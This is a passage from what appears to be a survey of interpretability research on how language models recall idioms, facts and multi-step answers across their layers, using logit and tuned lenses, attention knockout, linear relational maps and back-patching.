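Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to show that early layers strongly favour frequent tokens. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time for the model's final predictions. About 80% of these early predictions of frequent tokens had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues describe this as guessing and then refining, in which the model starts from common words when it has little contextual information and replaces them as it gathers more.

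On the same models, the plain logit lens showed the opposite. Most of its top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent, and it greatly underestimated the probability of common tokens there. Haviv and colleagues used the plain lens, so their early ranks partly reflect this bias. A tuned lens might well rank common words near the top in early layers and rare ones far down, which would change how much promotion each group appears to need.

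The early guesses may also come from the tuned lens rather than the model. If a state contains little that the lens can use, the lens's constant vector alone gives roughly the model's average output distribution, with common tokens at the top. The constant also dominated the tuned lens's readouts in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gupta and colleagues checked for one form of bias by training a lens with "the" weighted a thousand times less than usual. "The" was still the second most common top token in early layers, so its frequency in the lens's training can't be the whole explanation. The lens's constant could still raise common tokens as a group, including "the". The results show that common words are the best prediction from an early state, but not that the model itself predicts them there.

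The layer at which a word first reaches the top of the tuned lens's ranking also varies with the kind of word. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, this happened at around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and at around layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Idioms mostly end in nouns, while Wikipedia text continues with many small grammatical words, so some of the difference between the memorised idioms and the Wikipedia fragments could come from comparing different kinds of words.

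### Switching off feed-forward neurons

Haviv and colleagues also tested the roles of the layers by intervention. They took 100 idioms that GPT-2 Medium had memorised and zeroed some of the feed-forward sub-updates in up to three consecutive layers at a time. In each of these layers, they zeroed either the ten largest sub-updates or all the others.

In layers 2 to 4, zeroing the rest pushed the target from first place to an average rank of about 60. The effect fell steeply over the first ten of the model's 24 layers and more slowly after that. In the upper layers, the target usually stayed in first place but lost up to 33% of its probability. In the first layer, though, zeroing the smaller sub-updates changed every answer, and zeroing either set pushed the target's average rank above 6,000.

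This is better evidence for early retrieval than the curves, because it measures the model's actual output. It also fits the two phases, since early layers affect which word ranks first and later layers affect its probability. But the experiment included only memorised idioms, so we can't tell whether the early layers matter for memory in particular or for predicting any text.

The first layer matters for any text. Belrose and colleagues found that it was the only layer Pythia could not do without. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found the same sensitivity in GPT-2 and Pythia. When they deleted the first layer or swapped it with the second, predictions on ordinary text collapsed. They regard this layer as an extension of the embedding.

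The weak effect of later layers is also ambiguous. By then the right word may lead by so much that removing support for it only lowers its probability. Geva and colleagues found neurons for phrases such as "in large part" in the upper layers of their model. Such neurons could contribute to recall without showing up in a test that counts changed answers.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues put forward a more general account of what happens at different depths, based on GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They propose four overlapping stages:

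1. Detokenisation. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering. The model works out properties of the text that could be useful later, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling. From about halfway, many neurons together turn these properties into scores for likely next tokens.
4. Residual sharpening. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber those that raise them, and the model adjusts its confidence.

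On random text from a large web-based corpus, the distance between the logit-lens readout and the final output also shrank little in the first half of the model and then fell rapidly. Something like confidence boosting therefore happens without idioms.

The early stages suggest another explanation for the intervention results. To complete "make a mountain out of a", the model has to combine several words, and zeroing early feed-forward layers may disrupt this before the model retrieves anything. If so, early layers are necessary for recall because they prepare the cue, and the memory itself could be stored in later layers. The intervention doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

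### Do facts follow the same pattern?

Haviv and colleagues repeated the readout on 17,855 factual statements with the last word missing, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is". The statements came from a dataset that leaves out many questions with easily guessed answers. GPT-2 Medium completed only 786 of them correctly. In those 786, the answer's rank approached zero by layer 16, and its probability then rose quickly, as with idioms.

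In the last two layers, however, the average probability dropped from 0.62 to 0.21. Haviv and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, which often allow more than one good continuation. In 82 of the 100 cases they checked, the model's top five tokens included at least two correct ones.

This explains why the final probability is low, but not why the readout gave such a high probability two layers earlier. The sharpening stage may have lowered it. Lad and colleagues found that the readout sometimes becomes less certain in the last layers of Pythia models, and suggest that those layers tone down overconfident predictions. Alternatively, 0.62 may have been a poor estimate from the start, since the logit lens's probabilities aren't necessarily calibrated.

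A correct answer is also weaker evidence of memorisation when the model is completing a fact than when it is completing an idiom. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) note that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" either because it has stored the fact or because the name sounds Swedish. When they separated such cases, exact recall depended on feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, while guesses and rules of thumb depended on late ones. A set of facts chosen only because the model answers them correctly can therefore mix several processes that peak at different depths.

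### Early processing that the readout misses

More recent work on idioms, using methods that don't rely on a vocabulary readout, supports an important role for early layers. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so", where "old" fits the figurative meaning and "angry" fits the literal one. They replaced the output of one attention or feed-forward layer at the idiom's tokens with its average value, and measured how the probabilities of figurative and literal continuations changed.

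Only the first four layers made much difference. Replacing the attention output at layer 1, the second layer, lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. Oh and colleagues also ran the experiment on plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so", a kind of control that the GPT-2 test lacked. At layer 1, the replacement affected the paraphrases much less than the idioms. At layer 0, replacing the feed-forward output had a large effect on both, which is further evidence that the first layer's importance is not specific to memory.

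They then added a sentence before the idiom to make one meaning clear. Interventions showed that the model used this context mainly in layers 2 to 6, but the logit lens distinguished the two meanings only from about layer 8 in attention outputs and layer 10 in feed-forward outputs. Here at least, the lens detected the result several layers after the model had begun to compute it.

*Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) found similarly early processing in Gemma 2 2B by comparing hidden states directly. By layer 4, the final state of "That was a piece of cake" had a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that of "That was easy", while variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. Attention between the idiom's words occurred mainly in layers 0 to 2.

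In both studies the model has to interpret a complete idiom, whereas Haviv and colleagues' models had to supply the missing word, which may require further steps. Research on verbatim recall is closer to their task because the model also has to supply words. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied passages that Pythia models can continue word for word for 32 tokens. They estimated how training on each passage changes the model's error on it, and divided the change among the parameters. The learning was spread across the model but strongest in the lower layers.

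They then set to zero the tiny fraction of Pythia 1B's parameters that had contributed most, most of which were in attention layers. The model could then reproduce almost none of the memorised passages, while its average error on other text barely changed. A general breakdown is therefore unlikely to explain the loss, though Eichin and colleagues tested the result on the same passages they had used to choose the parameters. In models with up to a billion parameters, intervening on a single attention head was enough. Haviv and colleagues changed only feed-forward layers, so their intervention would not have revealed such a head.

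Later layers can matter for verbatim recall too. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal reduced it by switching off attention in the highest layers, without harming the model's general performance. Those layers need not store the text, though, because even a small loss of accuracy at each token can stop a model from reproducing a long passage. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time, independently, will reproduce a 32-token passage only about 19% of the time (0.95³²), though it would usually still get the last word of an idiom right.

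## How does a model retrieve a fact about a named entity?

Given the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", the model predicts the answer, "Apple", at the last position, so attention has to carry information about Beats Music there from the earlier positions of the company's name. Researchers can therefore study where the model recalls facts about the company separately from how the answer reaches the output. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by combining vocabulary readouts with several interventions.

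They call the named entity the subject, the rest of the prompt the relation, and the answer the attribute. They tested the largest GPT-2 (48 layers) and GPT-J (28 layers) on prompts from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They kept only the prompts that each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. They treated the first token of the model's answer as the attribute, even if it was only a fragment such as "Wash".

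### Blocking attention

An attention head gives each earlier position a score and turns the scores into weights with softmax. Setting a score to minus infinity makes the weight zero, so the head passes nothing on from that position. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They stopped the last position from attending to either the subject or the other words, for all heads in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They then measured the change in the probability of the model's answer.

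Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. This order was the same whether the subject or the relation came first in the prompt, so the last position seems to take in the relation before the subject.

The method blocks only direct connections in the chosen layers, so information about the subject could still reach the last position through a word in between or in a layer outside the window. The drops show that the blocked connections matter, but not that they are the only route.

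### What builds up at the subject

In "Beats Music is owned by", the last token of the name can attend to the whole name but not to the words after it, so what the model recalls at this position can't depend on the question. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* explains this with the example of Michael Jordan. The model combines "Jordan" with the information that the previous token was "Michael", then uses the combination to look up facts about him, including his links to both Chicago and basketball, because any of them might be useful later in the text.

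The logit lens gives this account some support. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the readout at the last token of "Iron Man" includes "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". To measure how often readouts contain such related words, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs about many subjects and removed common words and word fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the readout's top 50 tokens that appear among the remaining words for that subject. At the last subject token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%, well above the rate at other positions. Averaging the raw embeddings of the subject's tokens gave a rate of only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.

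The attributes rate measures whether tokens are associated with the entity, not whether they are true of it. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". "Thailand" would count if one of the paragraphs mentioned it. Some of the rise in the rate could also come from the logit lens working better in later layers. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole rise, because the rate kept rising in the last few layers, where the lens is more accurate.

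They then looked for the source of these words by zeroing the output of attention or feed-forward layers at the last subject token, ten layers at a time. Zeroing early feed-forward layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention lowered it by less than 30%. They call this process subject enrichment, which fits the finding that value vectors promote groups of related words. However, zeroing ten early layers probably disrupts much more than factual recall. The test also measured the readout, not the model's answer.

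### Do newer models do the same?

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran related tests on 17 models, including Llama, Qwen and versions of both that DeepSeek had trained further. Their version of the attributes rate also accepts tokens that are close in meaning to the Wikipedia words. Zeroing early feed-forward layers lowered this rate substantially in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In most Qwen models, zeroing early attention layers also lowered it substantially. In Llama 3.2 3B, early attention seemed to matter most. The researchers conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

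Another test by Choe and colleagues suggests instead that feed-forward layers matter more than attention layers. They added noise to the subject's embeddings, restored a clean hidden state at the subject, and then reset selected layers' outputs to their noisy values. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, resetting the most influential feed-forward layers removed 84% of the benefit of the clean state, while resetting the most influential attention layers removed only 8%. They give this test less weight for attention because information can bypass a disabled attention layer through other paths.

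Both results would make sense if early attention in Qwen assembles the name from its tokens and feed-forward layers then look up the facts. Zeroing attention would then lower the attributes rate even if attention stored no facts, because the feed-forward layers would have little to look up without the assembled name. Choe and colleagues also suggest that differences in how models split names into tokens may contribute.

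### Getting the answer out

The model still has to select one fact from everything it has recalled. Geva and colleagues read the vector that each attention layer adds at the last position and checked whether its top token matched the model's final answer, which they call an extraction event. In GPT-2, attention layers had at least one extraction event on 68.2% of the prompts, and feed-forward layers on 31.3%. The attention rate fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. It was 44.4% when they let the last position attend only to itself and the last subject token, so these two positions hold much of the information needed for extraction.

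At the extraction events, the answer ranked first in the attention output but 999.5th on average in the subject's readout. A few very poor ranks could raise this average a lot, but it suggests that the attention heads do more than copy the subject's top token. A subject can therefore have a high attributes rate even when the required fact is not among its top 50 tokens.

To test whether extraction depends on enrichment, they replaced the subject's hidden states with earlier ones when computing attention in later layers. Extraction events became up to 50% less frequent. The same replacement at other positions had a weaker effect. This is more direct evidence of a link between enrichment and retrieval than the 88% drop, although extraction events are also defined by a readout.

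The heads may also store some of the facts. Geva and colleagues checked this with Dar and colleagues' token-pair tables. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten strongest outputs for one of the subject's tokens. The tables only approximate what the heads do, because they use raw token vectors, whereas the heads read enriched hidden states.

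### Answers as sums

This account makes retrieval sound like a database query, in which the relation determines which fact the heads take from the subject. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda found a less selective process in Pythia 2.8B. For prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", they applied direct logit attribution to each attention head, split by the words it drew on. They found four kinds of contribution:

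- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy or Rome.
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, with little regard for the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward layers at the last position promote many countries without favouring the right one.

As with sums of value vectors, the right answer can get the highest logit even if no single contribution ranks it above every alternative. Suppose the subject heads add 2 to the logits of both Italy and Rome, and the relation heads add 2 to both Italy and Spain. Italy's total is 4, while Rome and Spain have 2 each. If these are the only three words, Italy's probability is about 79%, compared with 47% from either contribution alone.

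Subject heads can promote a fact even when it is irrelevant to the prompt. One head in layer 22 promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan, even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". This does little harm as long as the right answer gets more total support.

In the attention knockout experiments, blocking the relation might therefore lower the answer's probability partly because the model loses a direct boost to all countries or companies, and not only because it loses the information needed to select the right fact. Counting extraction events could also understate attention's role, because an attention layer that raises "Apple" to third place in its own output can help the model answer correctly without counting as an extraction event.

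*Summing Up the Facts* backs up the readouts with an intervention on the relation heads. Patching the outputs of the strongest relation heads did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads hardly depend on the subject. However, the dataset was small and handwritten, and an answer counted as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens. The paper also classifies heads by direct logit attribution, which ignores indirect effects.

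The mechanism may also help explain the reversal curse, the tendency of models trained on "A is B" to fail at "B is A". To get from A to B, the model enriches the representation at A's tokens, and an attention head then reads B from it. Strengthening this lookup gives the model no way to get from B to A. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, as the paper acknowledges.

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) finds that four open-weight models similarly combine two routes when the right answer depends on a year in the prompt. In the first, the year changes the hidden state at the last subject token, and attention heads read the result. In the second, the last position attends to the year directly, and feed-forward layers there promote the answer that fits it. The models use both routes on most prompts, and the contributions add up. Enrichment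 can therefore add different information to the subject's hidden state depending on what comes before the name.

### A country, then its capital

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, saw a different sequence in the readout at the last position. They gave GPT-2 Medium one worked example and then asked, "What is the capital of Poland?" The top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. In most of the models they tried, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, the country's rank improved first on average, and then the capital's overtook it. The switch tended to come about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

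The paper describes this as applying a function to an argument, with the feed-forward layer at layer 19 adding the vector that turns the country into its capital. In a test of this idea, that one vector replaced the feed-forward outputs in the upper layers on a meaningless prompt that repeated "table mug free China", and "Beijing" became the top token. Over a dataset of 248 countries and territories, the right capital became the top token 21.3% of the time, and its typical rank improved from about tenth to third. In about 37% of cases, the vector had no real effect.

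It may seem surprising that one fixed vector can produce different capitals. An example with made-up logits, ignoring normalisation and later attention layers, shows how this is possible:

| | China | Beijing | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at "China" | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Added vector | −3 | 4 | 4 |
| Result | 5 | 9 | 6 |

The vector promotes both capitals equally, and Beijing ranks first because the hidden state already favoured it. Much like relation heads and subject heads in Pythia, the vector and the state contribute different parts of the answer, "a capital city" and "Chinese" respectively. This would also explain some of the errors. When the state only weakly favours the right capital, another can rank first, as when the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

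The sequence disappears when the prompt already contains the answer. If the prompt includes the sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", the readout goes to "Warsaw" without showing "Poland" first. Merullo and colleagues also found no such sequence for relations that aren't one-to-one, such as a person's nationality. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals had only a weak effect, so the mechanism may be less general than the readouts suggest.

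It also differs from the account by Geva and colleagues, in which attention usually brings the answer itself to the last position. Merullo and colleagues suggest that when the subject's state isn't enriched, attention heads may copy just its name, and later feed-forward layers then retrieve the answer. Nobody has shown when a model uses each method, and one prompt could involve both.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that much of a hidden state is unrelated to meaning, and that this kind of arithmetic works only in the part that encodes meaning. Arithmetic on surface properties, such as a word's first letter, works much better in a separate part of the state than in the whole vector.

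### One linear map per relation

The sums in these accounts suggest that retrieval may be simple enough to approximate with a linear map. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this one relation at a time. Let s be the hidden state at the last subject token in some layer, and F(s) the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. Their approximation is

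F(s) ≈ βWs + b

where W is the average Jacobian of F over eight examples of the relation, and b is the average of F(s) − Ws. The number β is greater than 1 because W alone underestimates how much the output changes. The Jacobian lens uses a similar average, but over general text instead of one relation, and it leaves out the constant.

They tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. For almost half of them, the map's top token matched the model's more than 60% of the time. Applying the map to the subject's raw embedding worked much worse, which is further evidence that the early layers add the facts. Adding a constant without multiplying by W also worked much worse. This doesn't contradict the result on capitals, because there the country had already reached the last position before the vector was added.

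The map failed badly for some relations. It never matched more than 6% of the time for a company's chief executive, although GPT-J correctly named the executives of 69 companies. The relations with the worst results mostly have people or companies as answers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly in one layer.

They also ran the map backwards to edit the subject. GPT-J predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. If o and o′ are the final hidden states for the two musicians, the change

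Δs = W⁺(o′ − o)

should turn Miles Davis into a guitarist when added to his hidden state. Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest effects of W. Such edits worked best for the relations that the map predicted well, with a correlation of 0.84. For almost all relations, they succeeded more often than the map matched the model's answers. The map therefore finds directions that affect the answer, even where it is a poor substitute for the model's own computation.

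The difference between relations persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that the map matched OLMo 3 7B's answer 87.5% of the time for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father. To explain the gap, they built an entity lens, which contains no information about the relation. It averages the Jacobian over prompts of the form "Spain is known for", using entities of the same type as the subject. They measured how highly the lens ranked the model's answers for each of 28 relations.

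The table gives the correlation between each readout's score for a relation and how well the linear map works for it.

| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |

The map tends to work when the model already associates the name alone with the answer, so the difference lies partly in what the model encodes about the subject. The attributes rate doesn't help predict whether the map will work, because it counts associated words of any kind, and a person's readout can contain many of them without including the father's name. The entity lens is a less reliable predictor at the extremes. A map can guess a name's gender from only two options even if the name isn't "known for" it, while fathers and chief executives remain difficult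 even when the lens ranks them fairly well.

Rohweder and colleagues also tested the maps' two terms separately, using 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city. The complete map for capitals produced 12 of the correct capitals. It still produced 12 when they replaced its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant alone produced none. The constant therefore seems to carry the relation and the other term the subject, as in the sums above. However, the model itself produced all 22 capitals, so the map misses part of what the model does, even for a relation that suits it.

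Scoring only the first token can make these maps look better than they are. For 54 of 91 people, the model's predicted answer to where they studied began with "University", so a map could score well without identifying any university. The model can also confuse people with similar names. For the actor Barry Sobel, the entity lens showed "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel, so the surname seems to have determined which person the model recalled.

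### When a search vector loses the name

Losing part of a name also causes problems for systems that look up facts in documents. A dense retriever turns a question and each passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the question's. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) read the vectors of DPR, a retriever built from BERT, through BERT's original output layer, which DPR's training had left unchanged.

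After retrieval training, 63% of the words that a question shared with the right passage were among the top 20 tokens read out from the question's vector, and 53% were among the top 20 for the passage. Before that training, the figures were 16% and 8%. For some questions, the top tokens also included the answer, such as "motown" for a question about the record label associated with southern soul, which was the answer in the dataset.

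DPR failed on "Where was Michael Jack born?", although a passage stated that he was born in Folkestone. The word "michael" ranked low in that passage's readout, a problem Ram and colleagues call token amnesia. To see whether it was common, they took questions for which BM25, an older word-matching method, had found a correct passage. When DPR missed that passage, the lowest-ranked word shared by the question and the passage typically ranked much lower in the passage's readout than when DPR found it.

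This is only a correlation, so they tried putting the words back. For each token t, they found a vector s_t that BERT's output layer reads as t. They averaged these vectors over the tokens in the text, giving rare tokens more weight, and added the result to the original vector e:

e′ = e + λ · e_lex / ‖e_lex‖

where e_lex is the weighted average and λ sets the strength. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named entities, the share of questions with a correct passage in the top 20 results rose from 49.7% to 65.4%. BM25 still did better, at 71.4%.

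The method restores every word in the text, not just those the vector had lost, so some of the gain may come from adding word matching in general. But the readout did help in designing the fix. In a separate comparison on the same kind of question, using BERT's ordinary token embeddings instead of the specially fitted vectors lowered accuracy by 3.4 percentage points.

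## Does the unspoken middle step of a multi-step question appear in the hidden states?

To complete the two-hop prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model could first recall Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity, and then his mother. It could instead use a learned direct association between the song and the mother's name. Only the first route requires the bridge entity, so several groups have looked for that entity in the hidden states of models that answer without writing out any steps.

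### Testing each hop separately

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) ran three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts, which combine facts in 52 ways, such as "mother of a song's singer". For each prompt, they applied the logit lens at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the singer of 'Superstition'". Their entity recall score is the log probability the lens gives to the first token of the bridge's name.

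The score means little by itself because some names are more common than others. The researchers therefore compared each prompt with two altered versions that no longer describe Stevie Wonder. One changes the entity, to "the singer of 'Thriller'", and the other changes the relation, to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The second version is needed because a song title could raise the score for its singer's name by association alone, whatever the prompt asks about the song. If the model resolves the description, the original prompt should score higher than each altered version more often than the 50% expected by chance.

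The test for the second hop starts from the one-hop prompt "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Let p₁ be the model's output distribution for this prompt and p₂ its distribution for the two-hop prompt. The consistency score is

½ Σ p₁ log p₂ + ½ Σ p₂ log p₁

where the sums run over the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state slightly in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, and calculated whether consistency rose too. If the model uses the bridge to find the mother, a stronger "Stevie" should bring the two answers closer together. In a model with random weights, consistency rose half the time.

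| Share of prompts that pass, at the best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, changing the entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, changing the relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The first hop improves with model size, but the second does not. Both tests have a low threshold, since a rise in the probability of "Stevie" from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts as a pass. The consistency score also isn't purely a measure of similarity. If p₁ splits 60/40 between two words, a p₂ of 70/30 scores slightly higher (−0.664) than an exact match (−0.673).

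The results varied greatly with the kind of fact. In the 70B model, the first-hop pass rate exceeded 80% for 34 of the 52 kinds when the entity changed and for 38 when the relation changed. The second-hop pass rate exceeded 80% for only five kinds, compared with ten in the 7B model. Questions about the president of the country with a given anthem passed both tests more than 80% of the time in every model. Choosing the best layer for each kind of fact inflates these counts somewhat, especially in the largest model, which has 80 layers to choose from.

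In the 7B model, 46% of prompts passed both tests when the entity changed, compared with 25% expected by chance. But given the pass rates in the table, about 45% would pass both if the tests were independent (0.71 × 0.64). A prompt that passes the first test is therefore hardly more likely to pass the second, and the combined figure adds little to the separate ones.

### How often do models combine facts without a shortcut?

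These tests don't require the model to answer correctly. A correct answer wouldn't show that the model recalled the middle step, because it may have used a shortcut. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born can output "United States" without recalling 1984, because texts about Johansson often mention the United States.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a set of 7,232 questions to prevent such shortcuts. They searched 4.8 billion documents and dropped every question whose starting entity and answer appeared in the same document. They also dropped questions where the name reveals the bridge, such as the country of the University of Washington. For each model, they excluded questions it could still answer with the starting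 entity removed.

Their measure, latent composability, is the share of the remaining two-hop questions that a model answers correctly without writing out the bridge, counting only questions for which it knows both single facts. Of the 41 models tested at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, with 8.4%, followed by GPT-4o, with 7.6%. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it could write out its reasoning.

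Scores varied widely with the type of bridge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% when the bridge was a country and 6.7% when it was a year, while GPT-4o scored 84.5% and 5.7%. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge, so the low averages mostly reflect those questions. The country result is based on just 166 questions, but it held up when Yang and colleagues also excluded pairs that appeared together in a Google search, which lowered composability by only 3% in relative terms, averaged over five models.

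Scores were about three times as high on a set of questions with nearly the same mix of relations but none of these precautions. Much of the apparent two-hop reasoning in an unfiltered test can therefore come from shortcuts, though some of it is real. For the small open model OLMo 7B, the team could check the training data and confirm that the starting entity and the answer never occurred in the same training sequence. OLMo answered 13 such questions correctly at some point in its training. For 12 of them, it learned the two separate facts before the combination.

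Hidden-state readouts are consistent with the difference between countries and years. Patchscopes, which has the model describe a hidden state in text, produced the bridge (the unspoken middle step) in Mistral 7B more often when it was a country than when it was a year. This is a correlation across two kinds of question, and country names may simply be easier for Patchscopes to produce.

### The bridge at the end of the question

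A model produces its answer at the last token, so the bridge might also appear there. In *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens at this position in Llama 2 7B, using questions from MQuAKE, a dataset whose questions chain up to four facts. On average, the bridge's probability peaked in an earlier layer than the answer's. They rescaled both probability curves to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison shows the order of the peaks but not how probable the bridge became.

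The same order appeared when the question named the bridge, as in "What is the home country of association football?" In that case, attention can copy the name from the prompt to the last token, as it seems to do when GPT-2's readout shows "Poland" before "Warsaw". A two-hop question doesn't name the bridge, so the model must have recovered it some other way.

Li and colleagues also sorted the errors they could classify in 200 two-hop examples. The most common kind, at 36%, was to stop at the bridge. For example, Llama 2 answered "France" when asked for the head of state of the country where the artist ORLAN is a citizen. In another 12%, the model seemed to take a shortcut. It gave Italy as the home country of the sport associated with Giorgio Chinaglia, an Italian footballer, when the expected answer was England. In the example they show of each of these two kinds, the bridge's peak in the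 readout was lower than when the question named the bridge. In an example of a third kind, the bridge emerged only at the last layer, too late for the model to use it.

To test whether the bridge matters, they changed the hidden state so that the lens gave the bridge's tokens the lowest score in the vocabulary, while changing other scores as little as possible. Doing this in layers 15 to 20 lowered the probability of the correct answer, while suppressing random tokens had almost no effect. But a vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has coordinates, so one score can't change alone. Suppressing "France" will also lower the scores of words with similar rows in the unembedding matrix, perhaps including "Paris". Random tokens are rarely related to the answer, so suppressing them doesn't control for this.

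They then used the result to repair errors. At the last token, the attention outputs of layers 18 and 19 had the largest effect on the answer. Their method, CREME, edits the output matrix of one of these attention layers so that the two-hop question produces the output that the matching one-hop question would have produced. In Llama 2, the correct answer was more probable than the original error in 87.5% of cases after the edit, up from 59.5%. For paraphrases of the edited question, the figure rose from 35.7% to 52.9%.

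One edit also changed the answers to other questions with the same first hop. After an edit about the nationality of the creator of C. Auguste Dupin, a fictional French detective, the model's answer for where this creator died changed from Paris to Baltimore. Dupin's creator, Edgar Allan Poe, did die in Baltimore, which suggests that the edit restored the bridge. But the answer might also have changed this way if the edit had merely added something American to the hidden state.

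### Hopping too late

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced both hops through the model's layers and the prompt's positions. In one example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. The word "performer" comes before "Imagine", so the hidden state at "Imagine" can already combine the two words.

They tested four Llama models and two Pythia models, and compared two groups of questions for each. In the first group, the model answered both the two-hop question and its first hop correctly. In the second, it answered each hop correctly on its own but got the two-hop question wrong. They removed questions that a model could still answer when either the song or the word "performer" was left out.

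They used Patchscopes because it reads early layers better than the logit lens. They inserted each hidden state at every layer of the descriptive prompt, sampled three continuations each time, and counted an entity as decodable if any continuation named it. On correctly answered questions, they found the bridge at "Imagine" in 46–75% of cases, depending on the model. In the five smaller models, which have 32 to 40 layers, it first appeared at layers 5 to 9 on average. The answer was decodable at the last token in 71–86% of cases, first appearing at around layers 13 to 17. In the 80-layer Llama 3 70B, the bridge appeared at layer 27 and the answer at layer 31.

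The information also has to get from "Imagine" to the last token. Biran and colleagues tested for this by blocking attention between the two positions, seven layers at a time, and by checking for the bridge at the last token. They found signs of it with at least one method in 78–97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. In all six models, feed-forward layers were more likely than attention layers to have the model's answer as their top token. Geva and colleagues had found the reverse for single facts in GPT-2. The difference would make sense if attention often delivers the bridge and feed-forward layers then look up the second fact.

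A model may fail a multi-step question because it completes the middle step too late. Suppose it can retrieve "Lennon's spouse is Ono" only in layers 8 to 14. It can use that fact if it works out "Lennon" by layer 6, but if it does so only at layer 15, the layers that could have supplied the answer have already run, and the model fails even though it stores both facts.

Back-patching tests this idea. Biran and colleagues saved a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same prompt again and put the state back at an earlier layer in the same position. The state then passed through some of the layers a second time. In the example, layers 8 to 14 would process a state that already contained "Lennon".

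The table shows how often the bridge was decodable at the end of the first hop, the average layer at which it first appeared, and how often back-patching at this position could correct a wrong answer.

| Model | Bridge, right answers | Bridge, wrong answers | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56%, layer 8.9 | 41%, layer 9.1 | 41% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49%, layer 7.7 | 48%, layer 7.4 | 32% |
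| Llama 3 8B | 46%, layer 8.9 | 46%, layer 11.9 | 39% |
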